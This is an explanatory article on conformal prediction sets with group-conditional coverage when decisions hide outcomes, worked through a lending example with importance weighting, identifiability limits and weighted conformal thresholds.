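# Group-Conditional Coverage under Bandit and Selective-Label Feedback

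## Prediction sets, groups and outcomes that decisions hide

A prediction set is a set of possible outcomes that a forecaster issues for a case instead of a single best guess. The forecaster promises that, over many cases, the sets will contain the true outcome at a stated rate, say 90%. Coverage is the rate at which they actually contain it. Group-conditional coverage is that rate computed separately within each named group of cases, such as the applicants from one region or age band. People ask for it because average coverage can be good even when the sets nearly always fail for one group.

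Checking coverage requires true outcomes, and in many settings a decision determines whether an outcome is observed. A bank learns how much a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Outcomes observed only for cases that received one particular decision are called selective labels. In a related setting, bandit feedback, the outcome is observed only for the action the decision-maker took. Under either kind of feedback, someone may have to issue a coverage guarantee for a group with almost no observed outcomes, or decide whether to believe one.

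### Split conformal prediction

The usual way to build prediction sets is split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Suppose a lender wants to predict how much of a loan each applicant would repay, and assume for now that it has data on past loans with known repayments. To aim for coverage of 1 − α, where α = 0.1 means 90%, the lender proceeds as follows.

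1. The lender splits the past loans in two and fits a predictive model f on one part. The other part, n loans that played no role in the fitting, is the calibration data.
2. It picks a score s(x, y), a number saying how badly an outcome y fits the model's prediction for an applicant with features x. For a sum of money the obvious score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
3. It computes the score of every calibration loan, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as its threshold q. (The half-brackets mean "round up".)
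4. For a new applicant it issues every amount whose score is at most q. With absolute errors that is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 calibration loans and a 90% target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is $1,500 and the model predicts a repayment of $8,000, the set runs from $6,500 to $9,500.

The lender keeps the calibration loans out of training because a model usually fits its training data too closely. Errors on the training loans would be too small, and so would a threshold computed from them.

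The guarantee rests on one assumption, exchangeability: every ordering of the n calibration loans and the new one is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy it, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the proof in a few lines. Suppose no two scores tie. Under exchangeability the new loan's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the true repayment exactly when the new score is no larger than q, which happens exactly when the new score lands in one of the k lowest places. So

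P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X) is the set issued for an applicant with features X, and Y is the true repayment. In the example the probability is 90/100. Rounding up can push coverage above the target, though by no more than 1/(n+1) when there are no ties. The "+1" in the rank accounts for the new loan, which takes a place in the ranking like any other. The probability averages over new applicants and also over the calibration samples that the lender might have drawn.

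The proof doesn't require the model to be good. A poor model makes large errors, which raise the threshold and widen the sets, but the sets still cover at the target rate. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the extreme case, where the scores are random noise and the method returns a random selection of outcomes just large enough to reach that rate. Coverage reported without set width is therefore weak evidence of a model's quality.

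Too little calibration data has the same effect. With eight loans and a 90% target, the rank is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. By convention the threshold is then infinite, and the set contains every possible outcome. Such a set is called vacuous because it is valid but useless to anyone who has to act on it. At a 90% target, a finite threshold requires at least nine loans.

So the method requires almost no assumptions about the model but strong ones about the calibration data. If the loans with known repayments differ systematically from the applicants the lender will score next, the first step of the proof fails, because the new loan is no longer equally likely to take any position in the ranking.

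### What a marginal guarantee permits in a group

The guarantee above is for marginal coverage, which is averaged over the whole population, so it can hold even when one group is poorly covered. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. If the prediction sets always contain the true outcome in the large group and never in the small one, marginal coverage is exactly 90%.

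The general bound takes two lines of algebra. Let a group make up a share p of the population, let c be the coverage inside it, and let r be the coverage among everyone else. Marginal coverage is the average of the two, weighted by share, so a marginal guarantee says that

p·c + (1 − p)·r ≥ 1 − α.

Coverage among everyone else cannot exceed 1. Setting r = 1 and solving gives c ≥ 1 − α/p. Coverage also cannot be negative, so the marginal guarantee allows coverage in the group to fall as low as max(0, 1 − α/p). For example, a 90% guarantee over 10,000 applicants allows 1,000 misses, and all of them can fall in a group of 1,000.

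| Group's share of the population | Lowest group coverage under a 90% marginal guarantee | Under 95% | Under 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

A lender with only a marginal guarantee would need it at 99% to ensure 90% coverage in a group that makes up 10% of the population, which means wider prediction sets for everyone.

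This is a worst case, but an ordinary procedure can reach it. Split conformal prediction uses a single threshold for the whole population. If the model's errors in the small group all exceed its errors in the large one, the 90th percentile of the pooled errors falls at the boundary between the two, and the small group gets almost no coverage. In a milder case, 40% of the small group's errors exceed the threshold, so coverage is 60% there and about 93% in the large group, and the average is still 90%. If the errors have much the same distribution in every group, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, one threshold may already be nearly right for each. Whether they do depends on the data, and the marginal guarantee does not establish it.

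Group-conditional coverage rules the problem out by definition. It requires

P(Y ∈ C(X) | G = g) ≥ 1 − α for every group g,

where G is the applicant's group. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, credit Romano and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2020, for groups that do not overlap. Later work lets one person belong to several groups at once.

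Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when features vary continuously, no method can usefully guarantee each applicant 90% coverage at their own combination of features without further assumptions. Any method that guaranteed this for every possible population would have to return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α, even on well-behaved data. Guaranteeing coverage for named groups, each with a fair number of members, is a workable compromise.

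### When the decision hides the outcome

To audit a group guarantee, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest computing the share of held-out cases covered in each group and looking at the lowest share. This requires a known outcome for every case counted.

The name "selective labels" comes from research on bail. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, wanted to compare predictive models with judges, but a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, because judges choose whom to release. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, had the same problem when they asked whether machine learning could improve bail decisions, because data on crime after release exist only for released defendants. D'Amour (2025),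 in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses the term for any evaluation whose data come from the same decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve.

A model fitted to such records estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of the outcome given the features and a favourable decision D, but its users want P(Y = 1 | X), the chance given the features alone. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) makes this distinction. The two probabilities differ whenever the decision-maker acted on something related to the outcome that is missing from the features, such as a defendant's manner in court.

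More data of the same kind does not close the gap. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) point out in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that, as the sample grows, a classifier's error rate on the labelled cases converges to its error rate among people who received the favourable decision. That rate generally differs from the error rate in the full population. The same holds for coverage, which is one minus the miss rate. A lender that calibrates on approved loans therefore gets a coverage guarantee only for applicants like the ones it approved.

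### Policies, logging probabilities and weights

Generalizing from approved applicants to all applicants requires a description of how approvals were decided. The logging policy is the decision rule used while the data was collected. The target policy is the rule under which the guarantee is meant to hold. The two can differ by any amount. For example, the target policy may approve far more applicants than the logging policy did.

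For any applicant, the logging probability, often called the propensity, is the chance that the logging policy chose a given action. The importance weight is the probability of a case under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. It is the number of cases of that kind the target policy would have produced for each one in the records. If the logging policy approved an applicant with probability 1/4 and the target policy would certainly approve them, the weight is 4.

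In symbols, write π₀(a | x) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a for an applicant with features x, and π₁(a | x) for the same probability under the target policy. The importance weight is

w(x, a) = π₁(a | x) / π₀(a | x).

The formula is useful only under two conditions. One is overlap, which requires that every action the target policy might take had a positive logging probability. Otherwise the weight divides by zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that overlap often holds under selective labels. They note that in New Hampshire a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the court records may contain no outcomes for such people. More generally, cases that every decision-maker readily refuses never get a label.

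The other condition is ignorability, which means that the action taken is independent of the potential outcomes given the recorded features. It fails when a loan officer rejects applicants on hunches that are sometimes right. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022) assume ignorability under the name "no unmeasured confounding". They use importance weights to compute the conformal threshold, which gives prediction sets for an untried policy. Their finite-sample guarantee is marginal, so the bound of 1 − α/p also applies to it when the weights are exact.

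### Ten thousand loan applicants

Suppose the lender has 10,000 applicants, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. It approves applicants at random, with probability 0.5 in group A and 0.02 in group B, and sees the amount repaid only for those it approves. The target policy approves everyone, so the guarantee should apply to what all 10,000 would repay if given loans, even if the lender doesn't plan to lend to them all.

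| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of applicants | 90% | 10% |
| Logging probability of approval | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Expected number of repayments seen | 4,500 | 20 |
| Share of repayments seen | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Importance weight of an approved loan | 2 | 50 |

The count of 20 is an average over the lottery. Its standard deviation is about 4.4, so 14 or 26 would be unremarkable.

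Real lenders do not approve applicants by lottery, so this example is easier than the usual problem. Both logging probabilities are positive, so overlap holds. Approval is random within each group, so ignorability also holds, and the 20 approved members of group B are a random sample of all 1,000. The lender also knows the logging probabilities exactly. Any remaining difficulty comes from how many applicants in each group are approved.

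If the lender ignores all this and runs split conformal prediction at 90% on the 4,520 repayments it has, the threshold is the score at rank ⌈4,521 × 0.9⌉ = 4,069. Group B contributes so few scores that it hardly affects the threshold. In the worst case, all of group B's errors lie above it. Coverage is then about 90.4% in group A, zero in group B, and 0.9 × 90.4%, or roughly 81%, over all 10,000 applicants. The marginal guarantee fails for the target policy, although overall coverage on approved loans would still be about 90%.

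The weights restore the original group proportions. Each approved loan in group A counts as 2 applicants and each one in group B as 50, so the 4,500 approved loans in A represent 9,000 applicants and the 20 in B represent 1,000. A threshold that takes these weights into account can restore the 90% marginal guarantee for the approve-everyone policy. But because group B is a tenth of the applicants, that guarantee can hold even if the prediction sets miss the outcome for every applicant in B. The lender has only about 20 loans as direct evidence of whether this is happening.

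## Working out what the feedback reveals

The lender expects to approve about 20 people in group B. If it approved none, it could keep records for decades without learning how often its sets cover that group. So before counting outcomes, anyone who issues or judges a coverage guarantee has to work out which coverage statements the data could confirm. That depends on what the forecaster sees after issuing a set.

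### Five kinds of feedback

| Feedback | What the forecaster sees | Coverage of the issued set | Coverage under another action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full label | The true outcome, every time | Observable | Observable for any other set |
| Semi-bandit | The true outcome if the set contains it, otherwise only that the set missed | Observable | Any other set after a hit; only narrower sets after a miss |
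| Hit-or-miss only | Whether the set contained the true outcome | Observable | Only wider sets after a hit; only narrower sets after a miss |
| Outcome of the chosen action only | The result of the action taken | Observable for the action taken | Not observable |
| Selective labels | The outcome after a favourable decision, otherwise nothing | Observable only after a favourable decision | Not observable |

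Under full-label, semi-bandit and hit-or-miss feedback, the action is choosing a set, which does not affect the true outcome. In the other two cases, the action is a decision about a person or thing, such as whether to approve a loan.

Document search is the standard example of semi-bandit feedback. In *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) describe a system that answers a question with a set of documents. The user either picks out the right document or reports that it isn't there. In *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026) illustrate hit-or-miss feedback with a ride-sharing platform that asks a subset of drivers whether they are free. The part of the system that chooses the subset may learn only whether one of those drivers took the ride, not which one or who else would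 have accepted.

One threshold generates all the sets, so a wider set contains every narrower one, and the forecaster can use this to infer how other sets would have done. Suppose the issued set runs from $6,500 to $9,500. If the forecaster learns that the true amount was $8,900, it can check every other interval against that figure, as Yang, Kim and Park (2026) do in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*. If it learns only that the set hit, it knows that wider intervals would have hit too, but a narrower one might not have. After a miss, it knows that narrower intervals would also have missed, but not whether wider ones would have hit.

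An audit depends mainly on whether the forecaster can detect every miss. It can under semi-bandit and hit-or-miss feedback, so the coverage of the issued sets in any group is the group's share of hits, and computing it requires no assumption about where the cases came from. When the forecaster sees only the outcome of the chosen action, or only selective labels, a miss can go unrecorded. For example, if the lender rejects someone whose repayment would have fallen outside the set, its records don't show the miss.

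Papers use the phrase "bandit feedback" for different things, which can hide this difference. Gollapudi and colleagues mean that the learner finds out whether the set contained the true label. Wang and Qiao (2024), in *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback*, mean that the learner guesses one label and finds out whether the guess was right. If the set is {cat, dog, fox} and the guess "cat" is wrong, the learner doesn't know whether the set contained the true label, so misses can go unrecorded there too.

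A forecaster can estimate its coverage without bias even if it never checks whether the sets it issues contain the true label. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a forecaster that either issues a set or requests the true label, never both. Its estimate is unbiased because it requests labels at random, with a probability it chose.

### Coverage among labelled cases

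Under selective labels, some coverage figures are always available, and they are easy to mistake for the one the guarantee is about. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates three quantities in a setting where the forecaster issues one prediction set for each possible action and then sees the outcome of the action taken.

- Realized marginal coverage is the share of hits over all cases, counting only the set for the action taken.
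- Action-conditional coverage is the share of hits among the cases that received one particular action.
- Counterfactual coverage is the share of all cases in which the set for an action would have contained the outcome if everyone had received that action.

A lender can compute action-conditional coverage from its approved loans. A guarantee for the approve-everyone policy concerns counterfactual coverage, which the lender cannot compute directly.

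Take the 10,000 applicants again, and suppose the true coverage of the lender's sets is 91% in group A and 50% in group B. In expected numbers:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Applicants whose repayment would fall inside the set | 8,190 | 500 | 8,690 |
| Population coverage | 91% | 50% | 86.9% |
| Repayments seen | 4,500 | 20 | 4,520 |
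| Repayments seen inside the set | 4,095 | 10 | 4,105 |
| Coverage among labelled cases | 91% | 50% | 90.8% |

The lender sees 90.8% coverage in its recorded outcomes and concludes that its 90% guarantee holds, but coverage over all applicants is 86.9%. Group B accounts for 500 of the 1,310 misses among all applicants but only 10 of the 415 misses on record.

Overall labelled coverage is also almost useless for judging coverage in B. It would be 90.6% if B's true coverage were zero and 91.0% if it were 100%, a range about as wide as one standard deviation of the sampling noise in 4,520 outcomes. Splitting the records by group helps a lot here because approval is random within each group, so the figures of 91% and 50% are right on average. If a loan officer chose whom to approve, even the group figures could be biased.

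Qiao and colleagues ran simulations in which the true counterfactual coverage is known. They tested adaptive conformal inference, which widens its sets after a miss and narrows them after a hit. With five actions and a 90% target, its coverage on the logged outcomes was 90.0%, but its counterfactual coverage was 23 percentage points off. A reference method calibrated on every counterfactual outcome had almost no counterfactual error, yet its logged coverage was 97.3%. An auditor with only the logged figures would have picked the wrong method. In a more extreme run, where the logging probability could be as low as 0.001, nominal 90% sets covered only about 42% of the outcomes of one action. Qiao and colleagues designed these simulations to have strong selection bias. On benchmarks made from online-shopping logs and stock returns, the error of adaptive conformal inference was only 2 to 3 points.

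Evidence from lending points the same way, though it concerns risk predictions instead of prediction sets. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) used 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 44.9% of them funded. Applicants from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applications and 19.7% of funded ones. Because nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, they simulated funding decisions and defaults from models fitted to the real data. Testing on funded applicants alone understated the gap in predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions for every method, and overstated the accuracy of some methods. The simulated decisions depended only on recorded features, so the experiment leaves out any bias from information that the bank used but didn't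 record.

Some quantities can be estimated without outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a decision-maker can estimate each group's approval rate directly. The width of the prediction sets can also be measured without outcomes, because it depends only on features. Unusually wide sets for group B would be worth knowing about, but they wouldn't establish coverage for that group.

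### Three conditions and a weighted average

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* allows two readings of an unobserved label: it exists but is hidden, like a disease no doctor tested for, or it never comes into existence. Lending is the second case, because a rejected applicant has no loan to repay. Coverage in lending therefore has to refer to a potential outcome, Y(1), the amount an applicant would repay if approved.

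Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, list three standard conditions under which logged data can support claims about potential outcomes under another policy. Two are ignorability and a stronger form of overlap, in which every action's logging probability stays above some fixed positive number. The third is consistency: the recorded outcome of a case is its potential outcome under the action it received, so Y = Y(1) for an approved applicant.

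Let H be 1 if the observed outcome lies inside the set and 0 otherwise. Under the three conditions, coverage in group g under the target policy is an importance-weighted average of observed hits under the logging policy:

group coverage = E[ w(X, A) · H | G = g ],

where A is the action taken and w is the importance weight π₁/π₀. When the target policy approves everyone, the weight is zero for a rejected applicant, so the missing outcome drops out of the formula. For an approved applicant with features x the weight is 1/π₀(x), writing π₀(x) for the logging probability of approval. The proof treats applicants with the same features x together:

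1. Overlap makes π₀(x) positive, so the weight is finite and there are approved applicants to average over.
2. By consistency, H for an approved applicant records whether the set contains Y(1).
3. By ignorability, approval and Y(1) are independent given x. The average of w · H is therefore P(approved | x)/π₀(x), multiplied by P(Y(1) ∈ C(x) | x).
4. The first factor equals 1, because π₀(x) is the probability of approval. What remains is the coverage at x, and averaging over the features found in group g gives the coverage of the group.

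Qiao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for misses, one action at a time. Their proof also assumes that the forecaster fixes the set before the outcome arrives. An auditor who tests a set on the same repayments that determined its threshold would violate that assumption.

In the example, the formula gives (4,095 × 2 + 10 × 50)/10,000 = 86.9%, which is correct. To compute it, the lender needs to know, in addition to its loan records, how many people in each group applied, including those it rejected, and the probability with which it approved each applicant.

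The formula is correct on average, but a small sample can give odd results. If the lottery approved 26 people in group B and the set contained 13 of their repayments, the weighted hits would add up to 650, or 65% of the 1,000 applicants. Dividing the 650 instead by the total weight of the approved cases, 26 × 50 = 1,300, gives 50%. This version is generally slightly biased, but its estimate can't exceed 100%.

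Each condition can fail in practice. Consistency fails if the target policy would offer different loans from those in the records, for example at higher interest rates. Ignorability has to hold for everything that determines whether an outcome appears, including choices made by people other than the lender. In the Commonwealth Bank data, an application counts as funded only if the bank approved it and the applicant accepted the terms. People who turned the offer down might have repaid differently from those who took it.

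Chen and colleagues assume ignorability given both recorded and unrecorded features, which is far easier to believe than ignorability given the recorded features alone. But this assumption doesn't give the lender a usable formula, because nobody can adjust for a feature they don't have. When the decision-maker saw more than the records contain, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible values for performance, unless it adds further assumptions.

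Overlap can fail gradually, because learning algorithms such as Thompson sampling may choose an apparently bad action less and less often. Qiao and colleagues therefore exclude these algorithms unless something forces them to keep exploring. Taufiq and colleagues state a version of overlap that looks weaker, requiring that any outcome possible under the target policy also be possible under the logging policy. This could hold even for an action the logging policy never took, since another action might well produce the same range of outcomes. But their weights depend on how likely each outcome is under the untaken action, and the logs contain no information about that.

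### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose the lender never approves anyone in group B, and imagine two populations with the same applicants, features, approval rule and group A repayments. In the first, every applicant in B would repay an amount inside the lender's set, so coverage in B is 100%. In the second, every applicant in B would repay an amount outside the set, so coverage in B is 0%.

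The lender's records have the same probability distribution in both populations. An audit uses only those records, so if it certifies coverage in B with probability 95% in the first population, it also does so with probability 95% in the second, where the certificate is false. A larger sample, a better model or a more powerful test doesn't help, because the two distributions are identical at every sample size.

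The argument also limits what any method of building sets can achieve. For each amount y, there is a possible population in which everyone in B would repay exactly y, and the records again look the same in all of these populations. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in B without further assumptions must therefore include each y with probability at least 90%. If repayments can lie anywhere between $0 and $10,000, its sets must contain at least 90% of that range on average, so they are almost uninformative.

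Models still produce predictions for such a group, and the predictions can look reasonable. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) explains that many models fit the observed data equally well but disagree where there is no data. De-Arteaga and colleagues show how this can go unnoticed, using records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county sees an outcome only if a call worker refers the case for investigation, so they altered the labels to make the true outcomes of the screened-out cases known by construction. A model trained on the investigated cases made serious errors, but these showed up only when the test set included the screened-out cases. The researchers propose assuming that experts are correct about the cases they would almost always screen out. This assumption chooses one of the two worlds, and it may be a good choice if the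 experts are good.

A similar construction applies when overlap holds but ignorability is in doubt. Two populations can agree on every approved applicant and differ only in what the rejected applicants would have repaid, so both produce the same records. Approving applicants by lottery rules this out by design, but when a loan officer decides, the analyst has to assume ignorability. Without that assumption, the records determine at most a range for the group's coverage.

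### Score cut-offs

Many lenders approve everyone whose credit score is above a cut-off and reject everyone below it. This rule satisfies ignorability because the decision depends only on the recorded score and group, but it fails overlap because the logging probability below the cut-off is zero. Human discretion tends to cause the opposite problem. An officer who sometimes approves low scorers creates overlap, but may do so for unrecorded reasons, which can violate ignorability.

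Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2022), in *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*, study rules of this kind and apply their method to a Colombian student-loan programme in which regions used different test-score cut-offs. They split the value of a new policy into two parts, one from people whom the old and new policies treat alike and one from people whose treatment would change. The data alone determine only the first part.

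Coverage splits in the same way. Suppose the lender approves applicants in group A with credit scores of at least 600 and applicants in group B with scores of at least 650, and wants a coverage guarantee that would hold if it approved everyone.

- Above 650 it sees repayments from both groups and can compute coverage for each without weights.
- Between 600 and 650 it sees repayments only from group A. Using them to judge coverage in B requires an assumption about how the two groups differ, and such differences are the reason for wanting a group guarantee in the first place.
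- Below 600 it sees no repayments from anyone, and the two-world argument applies to both groups.

If outcomes change smoothly with the score, the lender can also learn about applicants right at a cut-off, but not about those who score 550. For the middle range, Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai assume a limit on how quickly the difference between groups can change with the score. They also assume that moving a cut-off doesn't change how people behave (a form of consistency). Below the lowest cut-off, they consider only policies that leave existing decisions unchanged. A lender could similarly restrict its guarantee to applicants who score at least 600 and say that it makes no promise about the rest.

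## Building prediction sets from logged decisions

The lender in the running example approves people from both groups with known, positive probabilities, so its records are enough to determine coverage in each group. It still has to build prediction sets from those records, in which group B is badly under-represented. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to correct such an imbalance by weighting the calibration scores. This method is called weighted conformal prediction, and most later methods for logged decisions build on it.

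### The weighted threshold

Under covariate shift, new cases have a different mix of features from the calibration cases, but outcomes have the same distribution given the features. If ignorability holds, approved applicants differ from all applicants in exactly this way. The importance weight for the approve-everyone policy, 1/π₀(x), corrects for the difference.

1. It computes the score Vᵢ of each of its n approved loans and gives the loan the weight wᵢ = 1/π₀(xᵢ).
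2. For a new applicant with features x, it computes the applicant's own weight, w(x) = 1/π₀(x).
3. It turns the weights into shares of the total: pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w(x)) for each loan, and p_new = w(x) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w(x)) for the applicant.
4. It places each loan's share at that loan's score. It places the applicant's share at infinity, because nobody knows the applicant's score yet.
5. Starting from the smallest score, it adds up the shares until they reach 1 − α. The score at which this happens is the threshold, and the prediction set contains every amount that scores no higher.

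Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes nothing, because the constant cancels in step 3. If the weights are all equal, every share is 1/(n+1) and the threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, as in the unweighted method. The share at infinity corresponds to the "+1" in that rank.

The threshold now depends on the applicant. Take the worst case again, where every error in group B is larger than every error in group A, and suppose the lender has exactly 4,500 loans in A and 20 in B.

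| | New applicant from A | New applicant from B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's weight | 2 | 50 |
| Total weight, including the applicant | 10,002 | 10,050 |
| Applicant's share, placed at infinity | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Weight needed at or below the threshold (90%) | 9,001.8 | 9,045 |
| Weight of all group A loans | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Threshold | Smallest error in B | Smallest error in B |

Group A's loans fall just short of the required weight in both columns, so the threshold moves up to the smallest of the 20 errors in B. Coverage in A is then 100%. A new applicant from B is covered only if their error is smaller than all 20 of those errors, which has probability 1/21, or about 4.8%. Coverage over all applicants is therefore 90.5%. Weighting restores the marginal guarantee but barely improves coverage in group B, which needs its own threshold.

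### Why the weighted threshold works

The proof for the unweighted method relies on the new case being equally likely to take any place in the ranking, which isn't true under covariate shift. Suppose we have a borrower from the records and a new applicant, and we know that one of them belongs to group A and the other to group B, but not which. Members of B are rare in the records, so the new applicant is probably the one from B, with odds of 50 to 2, or a probability of about 96%.

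Tibshirani and colleagues generalize this with a condition called weighted exchangeability. Cases Z₁, …, Zₘ satisfy it if their joint density has the form

f(z₁, …, zₘ) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₘ(zₘ) × g(z₁, …, zₘ),

where g takes the same value whatever the order of its arguments. Ordinary exchangeability is the special case in which every weight function equals 1. Independent draws from different populations also qualify, provided that overlap holds. For the lender, the weight function is 1 for each logged loan and w for the new applicant. The coverage proof then has four steps.

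1. Take the n + 1 cases without knowing which is the new one. Any ordering that puts case i in the new applicant's place has density w(zᵢ) × g, and g is the same for all orderings.
2. Each case occupies that place in the same number of orderings, n!. The probability that case i is the new one is therefore w(zᵢ) divided by the sum of w over all n + 1 cases, which is the share computed above.
3. The new score is thus a random draw from the n + 1 scores, with the shares as probabilities. It is no larger than their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α.
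4. The lender can't compute that quantile, because it depends on the unknown new score, so it substitutes infinity. This never changes whether the set covers. If the new score was above the quantile, moving it higher leaves the quantile where it was. If it was at or below the quantile, moving it higher can only raise the quantile.

The guarantee holds on average over all possible collections of cases, and it is exact for any sample size and any model as long as the weights are right.

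Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times and resampled the test cases so that two of the five features had a different distribution. With a 90% target, unweighted sets covered 82.2% of the shifted test cases on average, and sets with the true weights covered 90.8%. The coverage of the weighted sets also varied more from split to split than that of unweighted sets on unshifted data. The researchers attributed this to a smaller effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. When they ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only that many calibration cases, coverage varied by a similar amount.

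The proof also assumes that the population of new cases doesn't depend on the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. A lender violates this assumption if it designs a new approval rule from its loan records and then calibrates prediction sets for that rule on the same records. The rule depends on the calibration data, so the guarantee no longer follows. The lender can avoid this by designing the rule on one part of the records and calibrating on another.

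### When the set becomes vacuous

The finite scores hold a combined share of 1 − p_new. If that is less than 1 − α, adding up all of them still doesn't reach the target, and the threshold is infinite. The set is therefore vacuous when the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α:

w(x) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w(x)) > α.

Equivalently, w(x) must exceed α/(1 − α) times the total weight of the calibration cases, or one ninth of that total at a 90% coverage target.

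Suppose the lender calibrates on group B alone, where every loan and every applicant has weight 50.

| Approved loans in B | Their total weight | New applicant's share | Threshold at 90% | Threshold at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400 | 11.1% | Infinite | Infinite |
| 9 | 450 | 10.0% | Largest error | Infinite |
| 20 | 1,000 | 4.8% | Second-largest error | Largest error |

The weight of 50 cancels here because everyone in B has it, so the minimum is nine loans, as it is without weights.

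Pooling both groups makes vacuous sets much rarer. The calibration loans have a total weight of 10,000, so a set is vacuous only if the applicant's weight exceeds 1,111, which corresponds to an approval probability below 0.09%. An applicant from B would get a finite set even if the records contained only eight loans from B, because the applicant's share of the total weight would be about 0.5%. Nearly all of the remaining weight would come from group A. A finite set from pooled calibration therefore doesn't show that the lender has evidence about the applicant's own group.

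An applicant whom the logging policy would never have approved has infinite weight, so their share is 100% and the set contains every amount. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, note that the coverage guarantee therefore holds even where overlap fails. This agrees with the two-world argument. However, the protection depends on knowing that the approval probability is zero. A fitted model that estimates it at 2% would produce a finite set.

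### Calibrating for one action at a time

Lei and Candès extended the work of Tibshirani and colleagues to decisions by treating the prediction of a potential outcome as a covariate shift problem. To predict what people would experience under a given action, they calibrate only on the cases that received that action. The weights depend on which population the guarantee is for.

| The guarantee is for | Weight of an approved loan | In group A | In group B |
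|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1/π₀ | 2 | 50 |
| Applicants the lender approved | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Applicants the lender rejected | (1 − π₀)/π₀ | 1 | 49 |

The last row suits a lender that wants to know how its rejected applicants would have repaid. The 4,500 loans in A then represent 4,500 rejected applicants, and the 20 in B represent 980. If the guarantee is for a different population, such as applicants in a new region, the lender multiplies 1/π₀ by how common the applicant's features are in the new population relative to the old one.

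Lei and Candès replace the absolute error with a score based on two predicted quantiles, for example the amounts that a model expects 5% and 95% of similar borrowers to repay less than. The score is the distance from the true amount to the nearer quantile, and it is negative if the amount lies between the two. The final set is the interval between the quantiles, extended at both ends by the threshold or shrunk if the threshold is negative, so it is wider for borrowers whose repayments are harder to predict.

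If the logging probabilities are known, coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size, even if the quantile model is poor. If the weights are also bounded and no scores tie, coverage exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by the number of calibration cases. In an experiment that gives everyone the same chance of treatment, all weights are equal, so the unweighted method is enough.

Lei and Candès compared their intervals with established methods in eight simulated settings, with 1,000 cases in each data set and a 95% coverage target. Bayesian additive regression trees, a widely used flexible model, covered well when the noise was the same for everyone but fell short when the noise varied with the features, especially when the features were correlated. The weighted conformal intervals came close to 95% in all eight settings, even with estimated treatment probabilities. These settings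 favored weighting because every treatment probability lay between 0.25 and 0.5.

The approach extends to a policy that assigns different actions to different people by a fixed rule. For each action, the lender calibrates only on logged cases that received it and would also receive it under the new rule, again weighting each case by one over its logging probability.

### Target policies that choose at random

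Some policies choose actions partly at random, as recommendation systems often do to keep exploring. If the forecaster must issue a prediction set before the policy draws an action, a set built for a single action is not enough, because the policy may draw a different one.

Suppose the lender gives each borrower one of two repayment plans. In the records it chose plan 1 with probability 0.8 and plan 2 with probability 0.2. Under the new policy it will choose each with probability 0.5. If the lender builds a prediction set for each plan and issues the union of the two, the result tends to be too wide, because the union doesn't depend on how often the new policy uses each plan.

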